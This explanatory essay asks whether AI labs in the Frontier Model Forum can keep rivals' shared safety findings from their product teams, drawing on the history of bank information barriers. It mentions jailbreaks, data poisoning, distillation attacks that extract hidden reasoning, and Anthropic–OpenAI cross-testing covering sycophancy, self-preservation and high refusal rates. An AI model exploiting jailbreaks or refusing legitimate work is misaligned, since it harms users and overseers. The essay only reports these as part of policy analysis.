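# Can AI labs keep rivals' safety information away from their product and research teams?

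## What do AI labs share about safety, and what is an information barrier?

An information barrier is a set of rules, access limits and monitoring that a firm uses to keep confidential information in one department from reaching another. Older texts call it a Chinese wall, an ethical wall or a firewall. Securities firms built the first formal ones in the late 1960s, and law firms, auditors and consultancies have used versions of them since. They are now relevant to AI companies because, since March 2025, six of the companies that build the most capable AI models have had an agreement to share information about weaknesses in those models, attacks on them and their dangerous abilities. The six compete with one another, so a company that can use this information to reduce risk could also use it to build a better product or choose a better line of research, unless something inside the company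 prevents it.

An early exchange between the companies illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published several jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or arranging a request so that a model gives an answer its makers trained it to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belong, helped notify researchers doing similar work at the other firms, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on its rivals, so a researcher who gets such a notice will test it on their own company's model. If it works, the repair may mean new training data, a change in how the company trains the model, or a filter in front of it. The people who know how to make that repair may well also train the company's next product, and they have now learned where a rival's model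 is weak and may work out why. Little was at stake in this case because Anthropic had published its findings, but the agreement extends the practice to unpublished ones.

Such findings are shared safety information, meaning what one lab tells another about model weaknesses, threats or dangerous capabilities so that the other can reduce risk. A lab's safety side is the staff who receive this information for that purpose. Its competitive side is the staff who decide on products, model training and research direction. Some staff can be on both sides. A barrier would have to keep the information from passing from the safety side to the competitive side.

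### What the labs have agreed to share

The Frontier Model Forum was founded in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI safety and risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists its members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them signed the March 2025 agreement, which covers voluntary sharing of three categories of information.

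Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from. Threats are attempts to access or manipulate a frontier model without permission. A warning about a threat might include a suspected attacker, a route of attack or a technical sign of intrusion. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The Forum's examples are those related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy, which is roughly a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction.

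Of the subjects that Frontier Model Forum members share information about, capabilities of concern are closest to their commercial interests. A model that can work alone for hours, for example, is both a hazard and a product. The first sentence of the Forum's 2025 announcement referred to sharing information about "capability advances". *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, its progress update of February 2026, refers instead to "concerning capabilities". The change may only be tidier drafting, since the announcement also used the narrower term further down, but capability advances are what a competitor would most like to hear about.

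The Forum's fullest account of what members have shared is in its February update, which lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says it also used the channel to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests about biology or computer security that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. It gave no counts, did not name the firms that sent or received information, and described no exchange in enough detail for outsiders to judge how sensitive the information was or what a competitor might have gained.

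Roya News reported in April 2026, in *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*, that OpenAI had confirmed it was sharing information about adversarial distillation through the Forum. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it copies some of its abilities. US officials estimate that unauthorised copying costs Silicon Valley labs billions of dollars a year in profits. The labs also have security concerns, but losses of that size mean that members are already using the Forum to share information in which they have a direct commercial stake, though in this case they have a common interest against an outsider.

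More companies may soon take part. In February 2026 the Forum announced that it intended to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers, and in May it was still working on that expansion. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by the chipmaker Nvidia, plans a separate channel called the Shared AI Findings Exchange. The Forum has also proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks, which should make findings easier to share. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens the scale to the scores that security teams give to ordinary software flaws. With each added recipient, the sender has to trust one more company's internal handling of what it shares.

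The Frontier Model Forum has not published the agreement itself, so outsiders have to rely on the summaries linked from its *FMF Information Sharing* page: the announcement, the progress update and the May 2026 brief. The Forum says in the brief that recipients may use shared information only for listed safety purposes, one of which is fine-tuning models to close known safety gaps. None of the summaries mentions a barrier inside the receiving company or any rule about who there may see the information. The unpublished text may contain such a barrier or rule, but it would be odd for the Forum not to advertise it, because the Forum warns in the same brief that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear it will put them at a competitive disadvantage.

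### Why a bank needs a barrier, and what goes into one

Banks have long dealt with this problem. A large bank advises companies on takeovers and share issues, and so learns things the public does not know, such as that a merger is coming or that profits have collapsed. Lawyers call this material non-public information, meaning undisclosed information that a reasonable investor would find important. Other parts of the same bank recommend shares to customers and manage other people's savings. For much of their history, banks also did proprietary trading, which is trading with the bank's own money for its own profit.

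Varn (1984), in *The Multi-Service Securities Firm and the Chinese Wall*, described the legal conflict that results. The bank must keep the secrets of the company it advises. It must either disclose what it knows to the investing public or abstain from trading in the shares. And it must tell its own customers any relevant fact it has before they buy. Suppose its advisers learn that a client company is running out of cash. If the bank's brokers warn their customers, the bank has leaked inside information. If they keep recommending the shares, they are recommending something that the bank as a whole knows to be bad. The conflict arises because the law presumes that a firm knows whatever any of its agents knows. A barrier offers a way out because it gives legal grounds for treating the departments almost as separate firms.

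Like the bank, an AI lab can have one group of staff that holds confidential information from outsiders and another group, under the same management, that could profit from it. The lab's legal position is different because it has no brokerage customers and gives its rivals no investment advice.

Suppose a company hires a bank to plan a takeover. The deal team works in separate offices that only certain key cards open, and keeps its documents on systems that traders cannot access. It reports the deal to the control room, a group within the compliance department that manages the information barrier. The control room judges whether the information is material and, if it is, puts the target company on a watch list. Traders cannot see this list, which compliance staff use to look for trades in the target's shares that may have resulted from a leak. The bank may later move the target to a restricted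 list. It then stops trading the shares for its own account, and its advisers stop recommending that clients buy or sell them.

The deal team eventually needs help from someone on the other side, perhaps an analyst who knows the industry. Bringing that person in is called a wall-crossing, a recorded decision to give someone across the barrier a piece of confidential information. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority prefers compliance staff to act as gatekeepers who decide whether each crossing is necessary, who should cross, and when, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The regulator also found insider lists with wrong or missing entries. When a bank sounds out investors about a deal before announcing it, the information can reach people at the investor's firm whom the gatekeeper never cleared, according to a later Mondaq note. A lab that sends a jailbreak to a rival runs much the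 same risk.

Chief executives, division heads and central functions such as the legal department sit "above the wall", meaning that they see information from both sides. Firms usually handle this through recusal, so an executive who knows about the deal takes no part in decisions about trading the shares. Firms also control transfers between departments and impose cooling-off periods, during which someone who has held inside information stays off related work. The bank keeps messages and access records so that an investigator can later work out who knew what.

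In practice, firms have applied information barriers less consistently than this. In 2012 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, summarised examinations of nineteen broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. *Good Walls, Better Compliance* (Pinedo, 2012), written for the law firm Morrison & Foerster, reviews the findings. Deal teams sometimes told the control room late, and some firms waited for an official mandate before putting a company on a list. People with inside information had informal, unrecorded conversations with people who had sales and trading duties. Senior executives designated "above the wall" received inside information without any monitoring or restriction, even though they managed trading businesses. Some firms gave sales, trading or research staff confidential information for a proper business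 purpose but had no process for reviewing the trades that followed. The SEC (2012) also found better practice at some firms, such as tracking which employees had opened confidential files and checking key-card and network permissions. Most of the weaknesses arose where someone had a legitimate reason to deal with both sides of the barrier, as does a researcher who receives a rival's jailbreak.

### How barriers became standard

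Information barriers grew out of a change in insider-trading law. In 1961 the SEC held in *Cady, Roberts & Co.* that a brokerage firm had broken the anti-fraud rules by selling a company's shares after one of the firm's own people, who had a link to the company's board, told it of a coming dividend cut. The New York Stock Exchange responded in 1962 by telling brokers who sat on company boards to keep inside information from their partners, customers and firms' research and trading departments. Varn calls this approach "don't tell your partner", borrowing the name from the legal scholar Louis Loss.

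A leak at Merrill Lynch turned the advice into written procedure. An SEC hearing examiner described the leak in *In the Matter of Investors Management Co., Inc* (Blair, 1970). In the spring of 1966, Merrill Lynch was preparing to sell $75 million of convertible bonds for Douglas Aircraft, which told the underwriters it expected to earn $4 to $4.50 a share that year. The forecast fell to about $3.50 by late April and to between $2 and $3 around the start of June. Each time, Dean Woodman, who ran underwriting on the West Coast, passed the figures to Archangelo Catapano, the firm's senior aerospace analyst. He had a good reason, because he wanted Catapano's view on whether to go ahead with the deal. Catapano agreed to discuss the June figures with nobody outside the firm and only two people inside it besides Woodman. He then told an assistant and the head of the department that served institutional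 investors. The department head told the firm's institutional salesmen and contacts at two investment companies.

Later in June the news from Douglas got worse, and clients who heard it from Merrill Lynch sold more than 190,000 shares before the public knew. Meanwhile, Merrill Lynch's retail brokers were buying Douglas shares for ordinary customers.

Merrill Lynch settled with the SEC in November 1968 and agreed to adopt a written policy on confidential information. According to Dolgopolov's *Insider Trading, Chinese Walls, and Brokerage Commissions*, this was the securities industry's first formal barrier adopted under pressure from regulators, although a few firms already had informal ones. The paper also explains how Merrill Lynch gained from the leak. The stock exchange fixed brokers' commissions, so brokers could not compete for large clients on price, and many competed with inside information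 instead. In return, the favoured clients traded through Merrill Lynch or told other brokers to give it part of their commissions. Fixed commissions lasted until 1975, so until then Merrill Lynch had a strong commercial incentive to leak despite the new barrier.

The SEC did not promise that the policy would protect Merrill Lynch from liability, and it expressly left open whether the barrier would be adequate in all circumstances. The courts did little to settle the question. In *Slade v. Shearson, Hammill & Co.*, customers sued a firm whose brokers had kept promoting the shares of a company, Tidal Marine, while the firm's corporate finance department allegedly knew of its cash troubles. The firm replied that the law forbade it to use what that department knew. A federal trial judge rejected the defence in 1974, the appeals court sent the case back for more fact-finding, and the parties settled.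 The customers' complaint illustrates a drawback of barriers. When one works, part of the firm acts without knowing what another part knows. In an AI lab, a product team could release a model with a weakness that the safety team had already heard about from a rival.

Congress and the SEC settled more than the courts had. In 1980 the SEC adopted a rule against trading on advance knowledge of takeover bids. It excused firms whose decision-makers did not know of the bid, provided the firm had reasonable procedures to keep them from knowing. The Insider Trading and Securities Fraud Enforcement Act of 1988 has since required every US broker-dealer to maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of material non-public information. Information barriers had begun as one firm's concession in a settlement, and within twenty years they were a routine part of running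 a brokerage. SEC examiners were checking firms' compliance with the 1988 requirement in 2012, according to Mondaq.

### Restricting access and restricting use

Merrill Lynch's 1968 policy combined two kinds of rule that are easy to confuse: access restrictions, which govern who may see a piece of information, and use restrictions, which govern what those people may do with it.

The policy's main rule barred underwriting staff from passing a client's undisclosed information outside their division. Varn prints the exceptions, which let senior executives, the legal department, and research analysts whose views the underwriters wanted on an offering see the information. In such cases the policy also restricted use. Dolgopolov quotes the requirement that recipients use the information "solely for the purpose of" carrying out duties connected with the offering. Catapano had been one of these analysts,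 so the policy still allowed the kind of disclosure that had led to the leak of the Douglas figures, and relied on the use restriction to prevent another. It could hardly have banned such disclosure, because the underwriters needed the analysts' judgement.

A firm can test an access restriction fairly directly, since a log records who opened a file and a door system records who came in. A use restriction is harder to test because it governs what people do with things they already know. If a trader who has legitimately heard about a merger buys the target's shares, the purchase leaves a record that an examiner can ask about. But if a researcher reads a rival's account of a weakness and chooses one experiment over another a month later, no record shows whether the choice came from the rival's information or from ordinary good judgement. The researcher may not know either. Access restrictions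 have a different drawback, which is that a warning about a flaw is useful only if it reaches someone who can fix it, and a tighter restriction makes that less likely.

The Forum's published summaries describe a restriction on how companies use shared information, but not who within each company can see it. An information barrier would restrict that access, at least for staff whose help the safety side does not need. For staff whose help it does need, a lab would be relying on the kind of promise that Catapano made.

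### Legal effect and practical effect

An information barrier can protect a firm legally even when it fails to stop information from leaking. This is Tuch's central complaint in *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers* (2014). Courts and regulators accept barriers as an answer to the problem of conflicting duties, which lets a bank advise one client while it trades with another. Tuch reads the empirical studies as evidence that information often leaks from banks' advisers to their traders. Those studies date from 2014 or earlier, but a barrier's legal effect is distinct from its practical effect whatever the current rate of leaks.

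Tuch illustrates it with a deal from 2007. The telephone company Verizon hired JP Morgan to advise on a secret plan to buy Rural Cellular Corporation, in which the bank then owned no shares. While the advisers worked on the bid, JP Morgan's traders began buying Rural Cellular stock. Verizon announced the deal in July, and the stock price jumped 34%. When the *Wall Street Journal* asked about the purchases, the bank said its barriers had kept news of the deal from its traders. Nobody outside the bank could tell whether this was true, so the barrier gave JP Morgan a defence whether or not it had worked. Regulators were reportedly investigating but had taken no public action by the time Tuch wrote.

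*Financial Conglomerates and Chinese Walls*, Tuch's summary of the longer article, gives several reasons why such cases stay unresolved. Conversations seldom leave a trace, and any witnesses probably took part in the wrongdoing. A well-timed trade can always be explained by skill or luck. Clients can't be relied on to punish a leaky bank by taking their business elsewhere, because part of the harm falls on investors who are not its clients, and a company that makes one acquisition in a decade is poorly placed to police its adviser. The bank has a much stronger incentive to maintain a barrier on paper than to make sure it works.

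Tuch discusses two remedies. One is to remove the motive, as the Volcker rule partly does. This part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans proprietary trading by certain financial institutions, though Tuch expects exemptions and unclear definitions to weaken it. The other is a statistical test. A regulator would compare a bank's returns on shares it held secrets about with three benchmarks: its returns on the rest of its portfolio, other firms' returns on the same shares, and its own returns on those shares when it held no secrets. If the bank beat the market only on shares it held secrets about, and only while it held them, and other firms did not, skill and coincidence would no longer be plausible explanations. The test can reveal a pattern over many deals but can't establish what happened in any single one, and Tuch concedes that banks might game it. It also depends on trading returns, which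 anyone can calculate from prices, whereas a lab's choice of research project has no price.

A lab deciding whether to tell its rivals about a flaw needs their barriers to stop information in practice, and gains nothing from their legal effect. Writing thirty years before Tuch, Varn thought a barrier should protect a firm from liability where the firm had no marked economic conflict with the person suing it. Where the firm traded for its own account, in Varn's view, the law should ignore the barrier and the firm should not trade the shares. A lab that holds a rival's secret is much closer to the firm trading for its own account, since the lab itself would benefit from any leak. On Varn's reasoning, its barrier deserves little deference and abstention is the better rule. But a bank can stop trading one company's shares for a few months at modest cost, while a lab can hardly stop working on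 model autonomy because a competitor has sent it a warning.

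## Which shared safety information would help a rival build better products?

A lab would gain little commercially from a list of accounts that had attacked a rival. It would gain more from a description of a flaw and its fix, and most from a warning about what a rival's unreleased model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers all three, so a barrier strict enough for one may not be strict enough for the others. Without detailed accounts of past exchanges, any ranking has to be based on what a product manager or research director could do with each kind of information and how soon it becomes outdated.

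### Attack indicators and account patterns

Attack indicators are signs that help a defender recognise an attacker, such as a network address or an unusual pattern of requests. The best-documented case of labs sharing them concerns distillation. Three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic published the figures in February and called for coordinated action. The sharing that OpenAI confirmed in April also includes Anthropic and Google and is meant to detect distillation attempts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter.

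Labs benefit from pooling these signs because the copiers spread their requests over several providers so that no single provider can detect the whole campaign. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, describe this tactic in their September 2026 advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that labs could usefully exchange account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two labs can compare hashes to find out whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the prompt.

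Most of this information would be of little use to a product manager, with two partial exceptions. The first is a summary of what copiers asked Claude for. The NSA, CISA and FBI point out that copiers target whatever each American model does best, so the summary would also roughly show Claude's strengths. Hashing mostly solves this problem. The second is the names of suspicious-looking accounts, because some will belong to resellers or large legitimate customers that would interest a rival's sales team. Hashing doesn't prevent this.

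Account details may also be out of date within days. The agencies describe copiers whose software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. Patterns of behaviour probably last longer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, traces one campaign back to the first week of July. The campaign's operators were trying to extract the model's protected reasoning, the internal record of how it works through a task, which OpenAI leaves out of the final answer.

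Countermeasures against distillation are more sensitive than indicators of it. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional hearing in June 2026 that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by supporters of a bill to ease antitrust fears, says Meserole attributed this to antitrust law. The labs would also have had commercial reasons for caution. To make a model harder to copy, a lab might show customers less of its reasoning, limit how many requests they can send, or turn some customers away. A rival that heard about such plans in advance would know which customers were about to get worse service, and in what way.

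Even so, Anthropic later published an outline of some of its methods in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Early evidence suggests these methods cut the amount of data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Publishing them may have done Anthropic little harm, since a copier who fails with Claude can try GPT or Gemini, and Anthropic is better off if that fails too. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) favoured sharing threat intelligence because it also helps against threats other than distillation.

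### Weaknesses and the fixes for them

Fixing a weakness that a rival has reported makes a model safer and also a better product, because business customers pay for reliability. For example, a company that builds a customer-service tool on Claude or GPT gives the model instructions that it wants to keep secret from the public. Labs test how well models keep such instructions secret, and the results matter as much to buyers as to safety researchers.

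Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged findings of this sort in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their results. Claude matched or slightly beat OpenAI's best models at protecting hidden instructions, but was less resistant to jailbreaks than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke hallucinations (confident false answers), Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models refused less often but gave more wrong answers.

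A product manager at Anthropic would want to know that Claude refused so often, and a product manager at OpenAI could build a sales pitch around it. The findings were also useful to research directors. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's tests had broadly confirmed its research priorities. Its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had performed strongly. OpenAI said this reinforced its internal findings and that it would continue to prioritise research into reasoning. It also said that studying the two labs' approaches to hallucination was valuable. Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy, self-preservation and help with misuse, among other things, and one of Anthropic's aims was to "establish production-ready best practices", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

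None of this proves that either company changed direction because of what it learned. OpenAI described the findings as confirmation, and it had already launched GPT-5, with improvements in several of the same areas, before it published. But confirmation has commercial value, because a research director who is fairly sure of a plan can commit more computing power to it once a rival's independent tests support it. If the findings were unpublished, only the recipient would have that advantage.

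Information about how to fix a flaw stays useful longer than information about the flaw itself. A jailbreak is of little use once the affected labs have blocked it, while a training method that blocks a whole family of jailbreaks may work for several generations of models. The test datasets that Forum members developed for dual-use prompts could stay useful just as long. A lab that gets better at distinguishing a vaccine researcher's question from a weapon-maker's will block more harmful requests and refuse fewer legitimate ones.

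### Capabilities of concern

Suppose a lab warns its rivals that its unreleased model can find and exploit software flaws for days without help. The warning would help their safety staff prepare for attacks by such models. It would also tell a product manager who saw it what a competitor is about to sell. Labs commonly run dangerous-capability tests as a release approaches, so the date of the warning would also be a clue to the launch date. The manager could bring a launch forward, delay one to add a missing feature, or cut prices first. A research director could move people and computing power to long-running agents before customers had seen any.

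A footnote in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) still uses the broad wording of the Forum's 2025 announcement, describing the channel as covering "frontier AI capabilities", without the word "concerning". But even the narrower wording, with "concerning" included, excludes hardly anything a competitor would want to know about a model that is good at computer security or at working alone.

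This kind of secret keeps its value until the lab announces the model or lets the public use it, when rivals can test it themselves. Labs may now take longer to reach that point than they used to. Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model with unusually strong computer-security skills, only to a limited set of trusted partners, and OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as Just Security recounts. Staged releases are good for security, but they lengthen the period in which a rival can learn something from a private warning that it could not learn by testing the model.

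### What works and what has failed

Some of the most useful facts a lab may learn from a warning would fit in one sentence, for example, that something can be done at all, or that a rival tried an approach and it failed.

Suppose a research director is considering a $100 million project to make a model work alone for a week. The director puts the chance of success at 20% and thinks success would be worth $300 million. The expected return is $60 million, so the project does not go ahead. Then a colleague mentions that a rival has done it, without saying how. If the director now puts the chance at 70%, the expected return is $210 million and the project is well worth funding. The director may not need to know how the rival did it.

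News that a method failed usually helps a rival less than news that one worked. Suppose a lab has five equally promising approaches, exactly one of which will work, and each takes a month to try. Trying them in random order takes three months on average. Learning that one of them failed at another lab cuts the average to two and a half months, while learning which one succeeded cuts it to one. But safety warnings report many failures, because a responsible sender will say which defences it tried and which didn't work. Failures can also mislead, since a method that did nothing for a small model may work on a larger one.

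Both kinds of fact are hard to contain. A manager can pass one on by approving a budget or saying "I wouldn't bother with that", without naming a source or opening a file. The manager may not even notice, because people are bad at disregarding what they already know. An investigator who suspects a leak can at least look for an experiment that a lab ran suspiciously early, but an experiment that the lab skipped leaves no evidence.

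There is little clean evidence on how much faster AI labs move once they know a result is possible, because a lab that announces a result usually also releases a model that rivals can study or copy. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model that anyone could download, four months later. But the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek had been running distillation campaigns aimed at reasoning abilities since at least 2024 and used them to train R1, so DeepSeek was not relying only on the knowledge that a reasoning model could work.

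Broader measures also show that followers catch up quickly, but not how much of their speed comes from knowing what is possible. Meserole testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation has helped narrow the lead to between 4 and 6 months. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has measured the gap in cyber abilities between closed models and those that anyone can download. The gap was 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, according to Just Security.

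A sceptic could argue that a private warning about a model's capabilities tells rivals less than it seems to, because anyone can use past scores to predict roughly what the best models will do next year. Meserole told Congress that in early 2025 a team of researchers extrapolated past scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and forecast that the best models would reach 87% in early 2026. Leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos later reached 93%.

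That argument works better for general ability than for particular results. A trend in test scores doesn't show which lab will reach a result first, when, or by what method. People also disagree about how predictable Mythos was. Meserole considers it in line with the trend, while Just Security calls it a significant leap in cyber capabilities. If it was a leap, a rival that heard about it a few months early would have learned something valuable.

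### What the nine permitted uses would allow

The Frontier Model Forum lists nine purposes for which recipients may use shared information. Some would do far more for a product than others.

| Permitted use | What it covers | Estimated benefit to a product |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Better threat detection, profiles of attackers | Slight |
| Incident response | Plans and countermeasures for safety and security incidents | Slight |
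| Safety guidance development | Internal policies, governance and compliance | Slight |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spotting odd behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse | Slight |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and closing gaps in the recipient's own systems | Moderate: a more secure service |
| Safeguards | Better defences against known attacks | Moderate: a sturdier model, perhaps with fewer wrongful refusals |
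| Model evaluations | Safety and security tests, including benchmarks and simulated attacks | Moderate: some tests of dangerous skills also measure useful ones |
| Safe development of models | Safety-specific training practices, including synthetic data for fine-tuning | Large |
| Safety research | Research that promotes responsible development and enables independent capability and safety evaluations | Large |

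In a hypothetical case that illustrates the difficulty, Lab A tells Lab B that its unreleased model can do computer-security work alone for several days. Lab A also says that its usual filter missed misuse because it checked one step at a time, and each step looked harmless.

Much of what Lab B might do next is defensive and would not make its next model more capable. Its security staff can look for customers whose harmless-looking requests add up to an attack, check whether the company's servers would withstand such a model, and write a plan for shutting down a job that goes wrong. Its policy staff can decide who must approve the release of a model with the same ability.

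Under "safeguards", Lab B builds a filter that judges a whole job instead of each step. If the new filter is more accurate, it will stop more attackers and interrupt fewer paying customers. Under "model evaluations", Lab B writes a test that lasts several days. It has to give its model good tools and a fair chance to succeed, because otherwise the test could miss a real danger. The results show the safety staff how dangerous the model is, and they also show the product staff how close it is to being a useful long-running agent and where it usually gets stuck.

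"Safe development of models" includes training, so Lab B can use the shared information to fine-tune its model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The examples are synthetic data, meaning that a model or program generates them. Some are long tasks in which the model should notice that it is helping an attacker and stop. Others are long tasks that it should finish, since a model that has only practised stopping will refuse legitimate work. These examples also give the model practice at working for days without help, the ability that made Lab A's model both worrying and valuable. The Forum limits this use to "known safety gaps", and Lab B has stayed within that limit.

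Of the nine uses that the Frontier Model Forum describes, "safety research" gives a rival the most room to learn things that would improve its products. It is the only one described without a further phrase tying the work to safety or security purposes, so only the word "safety" in its name limits it. Lab B's researchers may reasonably say that they can't study the new ability without reproducing it. If they succeed, Lab B will know how to build what Lab A built. The phrase "capability evaluations" also lets them learn this, because they can't measure the most a model can do without finding out how to get it to do that.

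Lab B could take all these steps in good faith. The list would clearly rule out some conduct, such as giving Lab A's warning to the sales team, and the full agreement may define the permitted uses more tightly than the published brief does. But in training and research, a rule based on purpose would often permit safety work that also improves the product. Keeping the original warning from product managers and research directors would still help, because they could not use it to choose launch dates or projects. It would not, however, prevent improvements that reach the product through a legitimate safety fix.

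### When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over permitted use in the same summer that they tested each other's models. On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API, which lets other companies' software use the model, after discovering that OpenAI engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using the service to build a competing product or train competing models. Earlier that year Anthropic had also cut off access for Windsurf, a coding-tool company, after rumours that OpenAI might buy it.

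OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems "to benchmark progress and improve safety" was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Both companies said OpenAI could do this kind of testing, but they disagreed about whether that was what its engineers had been doing. An engineer who gives Claude and GPT-5 the same programming task can learn from a single run which model writes safer code and which writes better code.

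Reports differ on what Anthropic withdrew. Techzine (2025) describes special access with relaxed filters for the cross-testing and says Anthropic revoked "that access" shortly afterwards. Crouse says Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access but made an exception for safety work. Crouse's version is more plausible, because OpenAI says it ran its Claude tests over a public API, and it thanked Anthropic's researchers for collaborating when it published the results on 27 August. According to Techzine, both companies said the dispute had nothing to do with the cross-testing.

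In this dispute, Anthropic could close OpenAI's account when it objected to what OpenAI's engineers were doing, because they were using Anthropic's own service. A lab that sends a rival a written warning can't observe how the rival's staff use it and can't take it back.

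## Do banks trade on secrets from behind their own walls?

A company that tells its bank a secret can't watch what the bank's staff do with it either. But the bank's trades are recorded, and the records can reveal a leak that nobody saw. Suppose a manufacturer tells its lender in March that its largest customer has cancelled an order, and tells the public in April. If the bank's traders find out early, they will want to sell the manufacturer's shares before April. If the secret were a big new contract, they would want to buy. Traders who have heard nothing will trade in the wrong direction about as often as the right one. A single well-timed sale is therefore weak evidence of a leak, but if a desk keeps buying before good news about the bank's clients and selling before bad news, over thousands of announcements, luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

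Expertise is much harder to rule out than luck as an explanation for a bank's successful trades. A bank that has lent to carmakers for decades employs people who understand carmakers, and it may have chosen to lend to the ones it understands best. Its traders could do well in those companies' shares without learning anything from the loan officers. The strength of a study of leaks therefore depends on how well it separates inside information from expertise.

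### Matching loans to trades

*Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023), a working paper last revised in July 2026, is the most thorough attempt to answer this question. Germany suited the study because its companies traditionally stay close to one main lender, and its banks may both lend to a company and trade its shares for their own profit. European Union law forbids trading on inside information, but it lets a bank trade a borrower's shares while its loan officers hold such information, provided that effective internal arrangements keep that information from the traders.

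Two German authorities held the necessary records. BaFin, the financial regulator, received a report of every trade by every institution with a German banking licence. The Bundesbank, the central bank, keeps a register of all larger corporate loans. The authorities had never linked the two sets of records for supervision, so officials could not see the evidence of any leak, even though they already held it.

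The combined data cover 47 banks and 618 listed companies from 2012 to 2017, with about 168 million trades worth €3.5 trillion. Haselmann and colleagues also compiled 39,994 corporate events, such as financial results, profit warnings, dividend changes and takeovers. They classed an event as good or bad news according to whether the company's shares then did better or worse than the German market. They counted a bank as a company's main lender if it was the company's largest bank lender or had provided at least a quarter of its loans.

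For each event, they added up what each bank had bought and sold for itself in the previous two weeks. They could then compare a main lender's trades with other banks' trades in the same shares before the same event, and with the lender's own trades in other companies in the same industry.

The more careful test was necessary because a cruder comparison cannot show whether information leaked. When banks traded the shares of companies for which they were the main lender, those holdings outperformed the rest of their trading portfolios by about 4.5 to 6.1% a year. A leak would produce that result, but so would a bank's tendency to lend to companies it understands.

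### How often the banks got it right

Haselmann and colleagues call a trade suspicious if a bank buys before good news and then sells, or sells before bad news and then buys back. Many such trades must be innocent, because a trader who tossed a coin to decide whether to buy or sell before an announcement, and again afterwards, would make them a quarter of the time. Across all banks and events, the actual rate was 25.7%, so banks in general did hardly better than chance.

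Banks did noticeably better when they traded in companies they lent to. This comparison covers only unscheduled events that moved the share price by more than 2%, such as a profit warning between regular results. Banks with no major loan to the company made suspicious trades before and after these events 25.8% of the time. For main lenders the rate was 6.2 percentage points higher, or about 32%. Main lenders were also 9.2 points more likely than other banks to have traded in the right direction before the news, whatever they did afterwards.

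A fairly small number of leaks could account for this. Suppose traders with a tip always trade correctly both before and after the event, and all other traders do no better than banks without a major loan. Tips would then account for about one in twelve of the cases in which a main lender traded at both times. The share would be higher if traders with tips were sometimes wrong. A barrier could stop most leaks and still leave a pattern of this size, especially since a lender won't hold a secret before every announcement.

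The leaks were still profitable. Banks earned about €400,000 more per quarter from trading the shares of each company for which they were the main lender than from trading another company's shares. That estimate covers only the 33 banks that reported the holdings needed to calculate it, from 2014 to 2017. A main lender had eleven such companies on average, which implies about €4.4 million more per bank per quarter. Banks lost an average of roughly €66,000 per quarter from trading the shares of each company for which they were not the main lender.

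The €400,000 figure is a less reliable measure of leaks than the trading pattern, because it includes profits from the whole quarter, some of which may come from expertise. When Haselmann and colleagues compared a bank's profits from trading one company's shares while it was the company's main lender with its profits while it was not, the estimate doubled to about €800,000 but became too imprecise to rule out zero.

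### Why expertise is an unlikely explanation

Main lenders traded most successfully before unscheduled events, such as profit warnings, and their advantage was clear only when the news surprised other investors enough to move the price by more than 2%. If that advantage came from expertise, it should have been greatest before scheduled events, such as annual results, because analysts know the date in advance and can spend weeks preparing a forecast.

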